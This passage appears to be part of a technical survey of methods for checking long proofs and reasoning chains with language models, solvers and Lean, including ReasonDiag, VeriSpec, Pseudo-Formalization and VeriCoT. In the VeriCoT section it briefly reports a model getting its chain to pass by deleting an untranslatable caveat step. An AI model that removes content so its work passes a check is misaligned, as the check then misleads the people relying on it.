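A missing premise can also make a correct step look wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that uses PARC's one-answer extraction to draw the premises of long reasoning traces. A language model translates each step and its premises into formulas, and a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can all be true at once) checks whether the step follows. Any small gap or unstated assumption makes the check fail. A separate part of the tool looks up factual claims on the web.

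The team tested ReasonDiag on 13 traces from DeltaBench, in which people had labelled 1,171 sentences containing checkable claims. It flagged 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt flagged fewer of the errors (66%), but more of its flags were correct (43%). Chen and colleagues preferred high recall because a person can dismiss a false alarm more easily than search a long trace for an unflagged error.

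Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag, which displays premise links as lines between steps and marks in red the lines that carry an error forward. One user followed the red lines back from the final answer of a 97-step calculation and found that the model hadn't reduced a digit after borrowing from it. Users rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but the study didn't measure whether people found more errors with it than with plain text. A standing condition that applies to forty steps would need forty lines, and one user complained that the drawings became hard to read when many steps shared a premise.

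A simple precaution would be to give the checker all definitions, standing conditions and open case assumptions along with the premises selected for each step. These lists are usually short, and the extra reading is worth it to avoid missing "p = 2". Someone would still have to keep the list of open assumptions up to date.

### Grouping related statements before the check

Another way to find unstated dependences is to group statements by subject before looking for any particular error. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the OpenAI Model Spec, a long public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. Two of its rules may each be reasonable but impossible to follow together, even if they are in different sections and neither mentions the other.

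For example, under one rule, the model shouldn't change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes in code with a syntax error and asks for explanatory comments, with only code in the reply. The model can leave the error and break the second rule, or correct it and break the first.

The team's system, VeriSpec, splits the document into 405 rules. For each rule, it records when the rule applies, what it requires, its level of authority, and any examples and exceptions needed to interpret it. The level matters because higher-level rules override lower-level ones. Checking every pair of rules would take more than 80,000 comparisons, so VeriSpec sorts them into 45 topics, such as whether the model keeps to a required format. It then combines small groups at the same level of authority,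 which leaves 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.

Claude Opus 5 examined each group five times. To report a conflict between two rules, it had to describe a concrete situation s in which both apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why the attached context does not resolve the conflict. In symbols, with P for a rule's condition and Q for its requirement, rules i and j at the same level conflict if

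there is an s such that Pᵢ(s) and Pⱼ(s) hold, but no response satisfies both Qᵢ(s) and Qⱼ(s).

The table compares VeriSpec with simpler methods that used the same model. Two reviewers decided which of the reported conflicts were real.

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed | Cost per confirmed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | – |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 | – |
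| Text of each section, with the required arguments | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Rules grouped by section, with the required arguments | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, without the required arguments | 221 | 3 | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $11.12 |

For long arguments, the most useful comparison is between grouping rules by section and using VeriSpec's groups. With the same extracted rules and required arguments, grouping by section led to one confirmed conflict, between two rules in the same section, while VeriSpec's groups led to five. The whole-document prompts are harder to compare because they didn't require the arguments and the single prompt cost less than a tenth as much to run. The whole-document prompts often failed because the model noticed a tension between two passages but overlooked a nearby exception. Most of the false reports among the 221 were also conflicts that the context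 resolved, so the required arguments were as important as the grouping.

In a proof, the equivalent would be to group every statement about p, whether or not a later step cites it. Steps 4, 12, 31 and 58 would then be in the same group. This only requires identifying that step 58 is about p, which is much easier than recognising that it is wrong. It would not work if the list of topics left out the one that connects two statements. VeriSpec's definition also covers only conflicts between two rules, not those that arise only when three or more are combined.

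The ranking of the methods is also uncertain because it rests on only five confirmed conflicts. Nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains, so the experiment measures VeriSpec's precision (38.5%) but not its recall. Xie and colleagues reported all five conflicts to the developers of the Model Spec, who responded positively and began to discuss them.

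## Dividing an argument into blocks that state their own assumptions

A premise-only check can accept step 58 of the completing-the-square chain because the text of step 12 does not mention that p is odd. One remedy is to rewrite the argument before checking it, so that each part states its assumptions and conclusions. Formal proof languages require this, but translating a research proof into one can take experts months or years. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) proposes a looser format that keeps ordinary mathematical prose.

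### Modules of premises, conclusion and proof

A Pseudo-Formal proof is a sequence of modules

vᵢ = (Pᵢ, cᵢ, πᵢ),

where Pᵢ is a set of premises, cᵢ is a conclusion, and πᵢ is a proof of the conclusion from the premises, all in natural language. Two graphs connect the modules. The dependency graph G has an edge from vᵢ to vⱼ if the proof πᵢ uses the conclusion cⱼ. G must not contain a cycle, since that would make the argument circular. The scope graph T links each module to the one whose premises it inherits, so a line such as "in this section, let S be a vector space" has to appear only once. A module can have at most one parent in T, because two parents might make conflicting assumptions. The proof πᵢ may use its own premises and those of every ancestor:

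Pᵢ ∪ ⋃ Pⱼ, taken over all ancestors vⱼ of vᵢ in T.

The completing-the-square chain might look like this in the new format:

| Module | Own premises | Inherits from | Conclusion | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | p is prime | – | The claim for every prime p | Cases A and B |
| Case A | p is odd | Theorem | The claim for odd p | Step 12 |
| Step 12 | p is odd (repeated) | Case A | x² + x + 1 ≡ (x + h)² + c for some h and c | – |
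| Case B | p = 2 | Theorem | The claim for p = 2 | Step 58 |
| Step 58 | – | Case B | x² + x + 1 ≡ (x + h)² + c for some h and c | Step 12 |

To check a module, a language model reads its full premises, conclusion and proof, along with the premises and conclusions of the modules the proof uses. The model assumes those modules are correct, because each has its own check, but it must confirm that their premises hold where the proof uses them. For step 58, it must show that p is odd when the premises include p = 2. The two assumptions were 27 steps apart in the original chain, and the checker now reads them together.

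The scope graph works much like Jaśkowski's boxes, except that a module may use a result from a case that has closed. It can do so because the result states its condition, as in "if p is odd, then the square can be completed."

Step 12 has to repeat "p is odd" for this to work because, in the formal definition of a block check, the checker receives the cited module's own premises but not the ones that module inherits. If step 12 inherited the condition from Case A, the checker at step 58 would not receive it. The instructions for rewriting reduce this risk because they include restating assumptions that a reader would otherwise have to trace back through several earlier statements.

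The format also limits how a proof can reuse an argument, because a module can cite another module's conclusion but not its method. A step that says "as in step 12" must instead cite step 12's conclusion or repeat its argument. Neither works when p = 2, because the conclusion assumes that p is odd and the argument sets h = (p + 1)/2, which is then 3/2 rather than an integer.

### How much text each check needs

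Barkallah and colleagues prove that the amount of text in each check need not grow with the length of the proof. Suppose a proof has n modules, T has depth at most D, and the premises, conclusion and proof of every module each have length at most L, where D and L do not depend on n. Suppose also that the procedure for checking a module takes time proportional to the length of its input. Then a transformer of fixed size can carry out all the checks in about n calls, each with a context of length at most

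C · L(L + D + 1),

where the constant C depends only on the checking procedure.

The bound comes from counting what a checker has to read. The module itself has length of order L, and each of its at most D ancestors adds premises of length at most L. A proof of L characters can cite at most L other modules, because every citation takes at least one character, and each cited module adds text of order L. The total is of order L(1 + D + L). An earlier theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that a transformer can simulate the checking procedure by writing out its steps, and the assumption about running time keeps that writing in proportion to the input.

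In practice the bound is very loose. With L = 2,000 characters and D = 3, L(L + D + 1) is about 4 million characters, longer than most proofs. Almost all of this comes from allowing a 2,000-character proof to cite 2,000 modules. If each module cites at most five others, the bound drops to about 18,000 characters.

Some arguments that are hard to follow in one pass can still be divided into small blocks. In the resolution proofs that Nordström surveys, a reader who cannot look back may need to remember very many statements. But each inference has only two premises, so someone checking a block who can look them up needs only those two, however far apart they are in the proof.

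The theorem limits how much text each check includes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will judge that text correctly. Barkallah and colleagues expect shorter inputs to improve accuracy because models tend to do worse on longer ones, and they test this separately. The theorem also assumes that someone has already divided the proof into small modules. A proof rewritten as a single module satisfies the basic definition of a Pseudo-Formal proof, but then L grows with the proof and the bound is useless.

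### From the original proof to a verdict

The model that rewrites the proof still has to read all of it and keep track of scope. This may be easier than selecting the premises of a finished step, though. To place step 58 under Case B, the model only has to identify which case is open, without having to detect that completing the square depends on the value of p.

A translator can also introduce errors or silently repair those in the original proof. The instructions forbid both. In the experiments on competition problems, another call also compares each module with the original proof. It looks for stronger or weaker claims, missing or added reasoning, changes of notation, and assumptions that the translator wrongly added, dropped or inherited. If it finds a discrepancy, the translator tries again, up to three attempts in all. After that, the block checks go ahead even if discrepancies remain.

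The block checks produce a list of alleged errors, some trivial and some caused by the rewriting. A model called the calibrator compares the list with the original proof and classifies each error as real or not. It may also report errors that the block checks missed. The whole procedure can run k times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it. More runs raise recall and tend to lower precision.

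One example is a flawed solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. One lemma shows that a set S of numbers cannot contain both d and −d. Lemma 5.1 later uses it as if it showed that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The rewritten proof puts the earlier lemma, as it was proved, next to the proof of Lemma 5.1, and the block checker rejected the proof of Lemma 5.1. The method applies the same test to every citation by copying the earlier result word for word into the step that uses it. The team chose the example to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often the method catches such errors.

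### Results on competition problems and research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method, Pseudo-Formalization, with a direct check, in which the same model reads the original proof and lists its errors. They tested both with GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' collection of competition solutions. After eight runs, each method found around 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. When the task was only to decide whether a solution contained an error, Pseudo-Formalization found many more of the flawed solutions than the direct check did, but its precision was not consistently better.

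This improvement takes at least 20 model calls per run, compared with one for the direct check, because a rewritten solution has 9.9 modules on average and each needs a faithfulness check and a block check. The theorem requires that modules not get longer as solutions do, and they did not, but Hard2Verify solutions are short.

For longer texts, the team built ArxivMathGradingBench from mathematics papers whose authors had posted a corrected version and said which result was wrong. The benchmark has 100 papers with 109 known errors according to the main text, but only 35 papers after the final filter according to an appendix. Pseudo-Formalization found more of the known errors than the direct check at every number of runs and raised fewer flags that matched no known error. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

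The lead in recall was larger on these papers than on the competition solutions. This would fit with blocks helping more on long texts, but the papers also contain harder mathematics and different kinds of errors. The scoring is also imprecise, because a flag on any claim in a faulty theorem's proof counts as correct, even if the real mistake is elsewhere in that proof. Some unmatched flags may also mark real errors that the authors never reported, so the true precision could be higher than measured. On 35 of the papers, the method also beat the direct check with both the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4.

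The third benchmark records where each error is and what it is. It comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own research and experts referee the resulting proofs. The team kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 of them seriously flawed and 3 essentially correct. GPT-5.5 combined the referees' reports into a list of 24 errors and decided whether a checker's objection matched one of them. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search and first checked whether the proof addressed the problem as posed.

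| Method, one run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Formalization | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Direct check | 0.54 | 0.76 |

With 24 errors in total, this difference in recall amounts to about three of them. Extra runs raised the recall of Pseudo-Formalization to 0.71 but hardly helped the direct check. The result is encouraging because the proofs are at research level and precision did not suffer, but a few different errors could change it considerably.

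None of these benchmarks sorts errors by dependency distance. Two of the published First Proof examples are a wrong definition and a claim without argument, and a specialist might recognise either from the passage alone. The overall scores therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from faults like the one in step 58.

### Steps in isolation, steps in context and rewritten proofs

To find out which parts of the method matter, the team removed or replaced them one at a time on Hard2Verify.

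| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge each original step with the whole solution in view | Fewer false flags, but needs six runs (about 56 calls) to match the recall of one direct check |
| Judge each original step with only the problem in view | Precision 0.73 and recall 0.61 after four runs, worse than with the whole solution on both measures |
| Check the rewritten proof in one call, without block checks | Better than the direct check, worse than the full method |
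| Leave out the faithfulness check | Slightly worse than the full method, about a quarter cheaper |
| Leave out the calibrator's judgment | Worse than the direct check |

Judging each step with the whole solution in view takes about as many calls as checking the blocks, but its recall is low. This suggests that asking many narrow questions does not by itself explain the method's success. Rewriting the proof helps even when a model reads all of it in one call, so part of the benefit seems to come from stating the assumptions rather than from hiding the rest of the text.

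Checking each step in isolation worked badly partly because Hard2Verify also counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, and a checker given only the current step cannot detect that mistake.

The most informative result comes from the variant without the calibrator, in which the model only assigned the errors flagged by the block checkers to the original steps. This variant performed worse than the direct check, so local checks alone were not enough. The calibrator receives the whole original solution, regrades every step and can add errors, so the successful version of the method includes a full-context check. The labels may exaggerate the effect here too, because a block checker treats cited modules as correct and has no grounds for rejecting a step that merely inherits an error, whereas the calibrator is instructed to mark such steps wrong.

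### Directing attention without rewriting the proof

A less elaborate method leaves the text unchanged and tells the checker where to look. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) test three versions in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, all of which reject a proof if any check finds an error. The simple version repeats a check of the whole proof. The vertical version divides the proof into chunks of a few lines and runs one check per chunk. In each check, the model sees the whole proof but is prompted to examine that chunk closely. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, it makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

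Rejecting on a single objection makes sense if a checker often misses errors but rarely invents them. Similarly, discussing every step that any labeller flags catches more errors than a majority vote. In the experiments, majority voting hardly helped.

On IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad solutions with human grades, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions with one ordinary check and 85.0% with the three-round progressive method. The share of flawed solutions it rejected rose from about 66% to 82%. If seven checks had each independently wrongly rejected 8.3% of correct solutions, only about 55% of the correct solutions would have passed all seven. Evidently, either the wrong rejections cluster on particular solutions or the narrower checks produce fewer of them.

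Some of the rejections counted as false alarms were justified. Huang and colleagues read 20 supposedly correct solutions that GPT-5-mini had rejected and found a critical error in 10 and a minor one in 6. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense. A strict rule therefore works only with a checker whose objections are usually sound.

The team also used the checks to guide Gemini 3 Pro Preview as it revised its solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 13 points out of 42 without checks, 17 with 12 repeated whole-proof checks, and 22 with a progressive method of up to 15 checks. The progressive method used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated checks. Its five-point lead came from two of the six problems.

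Directing the model's attention to one part of a proof does not remove premises stated elsewhere. "p = 2" remains in the model's context when it examines step 58, but the prompt does not identify that line as important. Huang and colleagues found that examining chunks closely worked better than checking the whole proof once, whereas judging single steps in context did poorly in experiments by Barkallah and colleagues. The scoring may explain the difference, because one good objection is enough to reject a flawed proof, while the step-level test also requires the checker to flag every later step that inherits the error.

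### Writing out each step with its sources

Sun has the checker reconstruct each step instead of looking directly for mistakes. The model writes a more detailed derivation of the same conclusion and lists what it used from the proof itself, outside results and routine rules, the three categories in his definition of a valid step. At step 58, writing out the algebra modulo 2 would expose the error.

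Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the derivation is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source. It becomes "flawed" only if the model can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions do not hold. Another pass then tries to rule out the possibility that the fault is a quibble. The model also keeps a ledger of outside theorems, and a step that relies on an unsettled theorem counts as only conditionally complete. The model may split a step that is too coarse, but it may not replace the original inference with a different argument. A proof passes if every step is verified. It fails if the model confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

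The test used 21 AI-written proofs of problems from the first batch of First Proof, 11 valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a checker also had to identify a faulty step. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.33 | 8 |
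| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, written derivations with sources | 8 | 10 |

Written derivations caught every invalid proof, including one that all the other methods accepted. But checking one sentence at a time, without the lists of sources, was right equally often, on 18 of 21 proofs. It missed one invalid proof but rejected one fewer valid proof than written derivations did. Written derivations may be the better choice where accepting an invalid proof is harmful, but a difference of one proof in each direction is very little evidence.

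The checker rejected the three valid proofs because they relied on conventions they did not state. One was the proof about a subgroup of a Lie group, which passed once the checker also had the reference solution. The other two solved a problem about a positive semidefinite matrix and divided by its diagonal entries. The definition allows zeros on the diagonal, but specialists assume there are none in this kind of problem. Rewriting a proof into blocks would have the same problem, since a translator that isn't allowed to add anything can't supply a premise the author left out.

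Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when given one short request to find flaws or gaps. He suspects the model may have learned from online discussions of these problems. That is plausible, but it also means the test cannot show that an elaborate procedure is necessary.

### What can still go wrong between blocks

If every local check is right, a well-formed set of modules has no faults between them. Modules that use no others are true under their own premises. Modules that use only those are then true as well, and so on up the dependency graph to the theorem. This reasoning requires that every citation meets the cited module's premises, every symbol keeps its meaning between modules, and the top module states the theorem to be proved. A fault between modules occurs when one of these conditions fails and no check detects it.

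An incomplete list of premises often moves an error to another step without hiding it. If the translator left "p is odd" out of both Case A and step 12, step 12 would become the claim that the square can be completed for every prime. Its proof would fail at p = 2, and a good checker would flag step 12 instead of step 58. If the translator added "p is odd" to step 58, that module would pass, but it would no longer apply in Case B. The calibrator has to trace these reports back to the original error. The error goes unreported only if the translator repairs the argument or the checkers miss it in its new location.

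Omitted cases become easier to find. In the proof that leaves out the prime 2, the top module would have to derive the claim for every prime from two results, one for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and one for primes that leave remainder 3. Neither result covers 2. The checker needs only the theorem and the list of cases to find this gap, however long the proofs of the cases are.

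Local checks have more trouble with changes of notation. In the logarithm example, the translator might leave the base-2 definition out of the module that gives the derivative of log x as 1/x, and a block checker would then accept that module. For the First Proof experiments, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a step that compares the complete rewriting with the complete original to find missing definitions, renamed objects, and changes in strength, such as "every" in place of "almost every". Their calibrator for research papers may also report errors that "span multiple components".

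### Reviewing the whole proof after the local checks

A model could avoid the translation by writing its proof in blocks from the start. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to do this, and Stellar Colosseum, the proof-writing system by Lin and colleagues, already works similarly. It divides a planned proof into sections and records which earlier sections each one may use, so it can work on independent sections in parallel. A local reviewer classifies each finished section as ready, conditional or rejected. A section with an explicit gap cannot be "ready", and a failed section is retried without affecting the others.

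For the final review, several reviewers start again from the original problem and independently read the complete proof, with summaries of the local reviews available. They must continue to the end even after finding a fatal error, and their instructions include the warning that "a ready local verdict is not itself a proof". The system then merges duplicate criticisms and rejects the proof if any reviewer found a concrete fatal defect, however many others approved it.

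When a section uses an earlier result wrongly, the review lists both sections. This shows the writer that either the result or its use may need to change, which a label on a single step would not show. The system can then rewrite the affected sections, revise the outline or look for a new strategy. After a revision, it reviews the whole proof again, because a changed section may no longer support the later sections that depend on it.

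The evidence that this final review helps is indirect. Lin and colleagues tested Stellar Colosseum on TCS-Bench, 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers. An automated grader with access to a reference proof marked the proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of the theorems when asked directly and 54.0% as part of the system. But the system also explores strategies, writes many candidate sections and retries failed ones, and the team did not test it without the final review.

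A comparison of ways to choose between proofs gives more information about the review itself. The team had two proofs of each theorem, one from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which proved 55.0% of the theorems on its own.

| How to choose between the two proofs | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 54.5% |
| By the verdict of the Gemini 3.1 Pro system's own verifier | 64.7% |
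| By eight new critiques from Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.0% |
| Always correctly, whenever either proof is right | 77.3% |

The system's own verdicts gave almost half of the possible improvement over a random choice, and the new critiques gave nearly three quarters. The critiques came from a different model, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro proof counted as acceptable if at least five of the eight were favorable. The system's verifier had therefore missed faults or rejected good proofs that the other model judged correctly. The comparison doesn't show how many of these faults lay between sections, or whether a different model would have done as well with only the local reviews.

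## Letting a formal system keep track of what is in force

Rewriting a proof in blocks puts a step's conditions next to the step, but a language model still has to judge whether they hold. A proof assistant checks this mechanically. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if every inference follows fixed rules. Lean is common in AI research, and Isabelle and Coq are older alternatives.

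### Hypotheses and goals

At every point in a proof, Lean keeps a list of hypotheses and a goal, the statement still to be proved. The user changes them with tactics, which *PROOFFLOW* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes as small programs that perform logical inferences. The table shows how the hypotheses and the goal would change in the completing-the-square chain.

| Point in the proof | Hypotheses | Goal |
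|---|---|---|
| Start | p is prime | The claim for p |
| Case A | p is prime, p is odd | The claim for p |
| Case B | p is prime, p = 2 | The claim for p |
| Step 58, after citing step 12 | p is prime, p = 2 | p is odd |

Lean's list of hypotheses records what is in force at each point in the proof. When the user splits the proof into two cases, Lean replaces the goal with a goal for each, and each has its own list, so "p is odd" never appears in the list for Case B. Finishing a case removes its assumption, as closing a box does in natural deduction.

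In Lean, step 12 would be the lemma that if p is an odd prime, there are h and c such that x² + x + 1 = (x + h)² + c for every x modulo p. A user who cites this lemma at step 58 gets a new goal, to prove that p is odd. Since p = 2, the user would have to prove that 2 is odd, so the proof cannot continue.

Repeating the argument of step 12 with h = 1/2 also fails, because the rule that gives 2h = 1 requires a proof that 2 is not zero. Lean accepts the expression 1/2 without this proof because Mathlib, its main mathematical library, defines division by zero to give 0. The error therefore appears only when the user tries to use a property of h. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (Brugger, Keusch and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter tools for verifying programs, in which just writing y/z requires a proof that z is not zero.

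Either way, nobody has to remember step 31. The condition on step 12 is part of the lemma, and Lean requires a proof of it wherever the lemma is used. Some tactics also search all the hypotheses, so a proof can use an assumption that the user doesn't mention. A user may put off a proof by writing "sorry" in its place, which Lean accepts with a warning.

### Testing a step against everything established so far

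Most chains of reasoning aren't written in a formal language, so they have to be translated into one. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) has a language model do this one step at a time. A solver called Z3 then tests each translated step against 𝓕, the set of formulas for the steps and premises accepted so far. In the following procedure, 𝓕 ⊨ F means that F must be true if everything in 𝓕 is.

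1. The model translates step i into a formula Fᵢ. If it fails after several attempts, the step is "untranslatable".
2. If 𝓕 ⊨ not Fᵢ, the step is a "contradiction".
3. If 𝓕 ⊨ Fᵢ, the step passes and joins 𝓕.
4. Otherwise, the model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The program discards any that contradict 𝓕. If the remaining premises and 𝓕 together entail Fᵢ, the step passes, and both it and the premises join 𝓕. If not, the step is "ungrounded".

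For example, a chain establishes that Charlie was born in 2005 and then claims that he is at most 18 in 2023. That limit does not follow from the birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Under the paper's own rules, the claim "at most 15" would be ungrounded. The paper says it would contradict the added premise, but someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18.

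The method of Mukherjee and colleagues relies on a model to select the relevant earlier steps. VeriCoT instead gives the solver all of 𝓕, so the model only has to find premises that the chain never stated. The solver can also find conflicts that comparing claims in pairs would miss. In one biomedical chain, a step states that a type of channel in cell membranes lets through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. Two steps later, the chain states that the channel lets large therapeutic molecules through. These claims conflict only when combined with a premise supplied by the model, that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

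However, 𝓕 contains only what the model has translated. One chain about animals included the claim that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. The puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog, which refutes the claim as the model translated it. That fact was not in 𝓕, so VeriCoT reported the step as ungrounded, not as a contradiction.

The procedure also has no way to close a case. If "p is odd" had been added to 𝓕 at step 4, "p = 2" at step 31 would count as a contradiction and would not be added. The solver would then test step 58 with "p is odd" still in 𝓕 and could accept it. A translator could avoid this by writing every step in a case as a conditional, such as "if p = 2, then …", but would have to keep track of which case is open.

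Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also translated them. The last column shows how many chains passed when the model could not add premises.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall | Passed without added premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter: puzzles with facts and rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 3.3% |
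| BioASQ: biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 2.9% |
| SARA: tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 0.6% |

In the puzzles, passing was a good sign that a chain's answer was correct. On BioASQ it meant little, since about 86 chains passed and only two or three more of them had correct answers than the overall rate would predict. These figures measure only whether answers were correct, so they don't show how many accepted steps were valid. The last column shows how much ordinary reasoning leaves unstated.

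Most failures were ungrounded steps. After the model was given the errors and revised its chains, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but translation failures stayed almost as common. One step in a tax case, "there might be jurisdictional implications", could not be translated because the solver's language cannot express a mere possibility. The model got the chain to pass by deleting that step. The deletion was harmless here, but this kind of revision can also remove a necessary caveat.

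The added premises are another weak point. A second check by a language model rejected 7% to 16% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the translated chain follows from the premises the model found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and current models would probably translate better.

### Steps that do not follow from the premises they cite

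A formal check can also use only the premises that a step cites. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model to write each step with a formal conclusion and a list of fewer than five dependencies. A prover then checks whether the conclusion follows from those dependencies. The model's reward is 1 if its answer is correct and every step passes, and 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails. The team had first asked models of this size to write Lean proofs directly, but only a small fraction of the proofs compiled.

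This kind of check depends on complete citations, and people often leave something out. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems with human-written derivations that list the premises or earlier steps behind each step. The language model o3-mini translated the steps, and Z3 tested whether each one followed from the premises and steps cited for it.

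| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| No usable translation | 143 |
| Not tested, usually because a cited step was missing | 66 |
| Follows from the cited premises | 1,075 |
| Follows only from the problem's full set of premises | 191 |
| Does not follow even from the full set | 39 |

Of the 1,305 steps that Z3 tested, 230 (17.6%) did not follow from the premises they cited. One derivation concluded that some German politician belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. It cited the premise about the man's two memberships but not the premise that he was a German politician.

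Ansari and Liza examined the 39 steps that failed both tests and attributed 21 to human reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to errors in the dataset's formal premises. In one of the human errors, the writer concluded that a song was not a particular thing from the statement that it was not that thing and two others all at once.

The second test does not fully separate missing citations from bad reasoning, though. A person may draw a conclusion that does not follow from the premise they used but happens to follow from the others. Such a step would be among the 191, which Ansari and Liza did not classify by hand. In most of those steps the fault is probably in the citation, as with the politician, but the solver's output does not show which ones.

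The formal premises were often unreliable. People had labelled each conclusion as true or false given the premises, but in the 763 labelled problems whose formulas a program could read, the formulas supported the label in only 409. Common faults included inconsistent names for the same thing. The team excluded the other 354 problems, along with 23 of the 409 that had needed a parenthesis repaired, so the results cover only the 386 problems whose formulas worked best. An audit of 50 steps that had passed found that 46 were translated faithfully.

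### When the prover takes another route

Giving a prover all the premises avoids flagging valid steps just because their citations are incomplete, but it can hide a faulty step, because the prover may find a different proof from the one the author wrote. One text in the tests by Cabral and colleagues proves that if an arithmetic sequence has a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 11, then a₅ = 17. It first derives a common difference of d = 3 and then adds 4d to a₁. A prover with access to every earlier statement proved the last step from the given values and a₅ = a₁ + 4d, without using the lines that derived d = 3.

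Those lines were correct. But suppose the text had said "since both terms are positive, d = 3". The inference is invalid, but a prover that has access to a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 11 will prove d = 3 anyway. Similarly, a prover asked to show that x² + x + 1 has no root modulo 2 can try x = 0 and x = 1 without using step 58. This is fine for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone grading the argument or labelling its steps needs to know whether each step follows from the reasons the text gives, which the formal proof doesn't show.

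Cabral and colleagues designed ProofFlow to preserve the author's line of argument. A language model first draws a graph of which steps depend on which. A second model turns each step into a separate Lean lemma whose hypotheses are only that step's premises, and a third tries to prove the lemma. If the third model fails, it tries to prove the negation. If that succeeds, the original statement was wrong or imprecise. At step 58, a correct graph would supply "p = 2" as a premise, and two values of x would be enough to prove the negation, because the left side is 1 at both but the right side takes two different values.

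The team measured success on 184 undergraduate problems with the score

(1/n) · (f₁c₁d₁ + f₂c₂d₂ + … + fₙcₙdₙ),

where n is the number of steps, fᵢ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the Lean statement matches the meaning of step i, cᵢ is 1 if the code compiles, and dᵢ is 1 if the proof uses the right premises. Otherwise cᵢ and dᵢ are 0. A language model judged the meaning. The table shows the results with the stronger models and up to five attempts at each stage.

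| Method | Score | Proofs in which every step compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Each step gets only its own premises | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| Each step gets everything before it | 0.417 | 35.3% |
| Whole proof translated at once | 0.123 | 14.1% |
| Steps translated in order into one Lean proof | 0.072 | 0.5% |

The first method has an advantage in the score because dᵢ is automatically 1 when the system enforces the graph. The prover's completion rates are better evidence for restricting the premises. It completed 74.2% of the steps with restricted premises and 68.1% with all the earlier statements. This could be because irrelevant statements distract a prover that is itself a language model.

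Translation was the main difficulty. Compiling is weak evidence that a translation is right: with restricted premises, 93.9% of the Lean statements compiled, but 38.9% of the steps failed at the translation stage, mostly because the Lean statement meant something different from the original.

About 2% of the steps had a fault in the original text, and some of these faults were forgotten conditions. One step used the angle of a complex number z without requiring z ≠ 0. Another relied on a quadratic polynomial having two roots, but the polynomial is not quadratic when Y = 0.

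These results and those on P-FOLIO support using different sets of premises. Checking a step against only the premises it cites follows the author's reasoning but rejects many steps whose citations are incomplete, while checking it against all the premises accepts those steps along with some bad inferences. Running both checks, as Ansari and Liza do, at least identifies the steps where the results differ, which a person can then review.

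### Definitions, assumptions and missing libraries

A proof assistant checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether the definitions are the intended ones. If a file defines log as the natural logarithm when the problem meant base 2, every later step may be valid, but the final theorem will still be about a different problem. If the translator writes "for every odd prime" instead of "for every prime", Case B never arises and Lean reports no error. A reader therefore has to compare the theorem and its definitions with the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but in a research field the definitions may be long.

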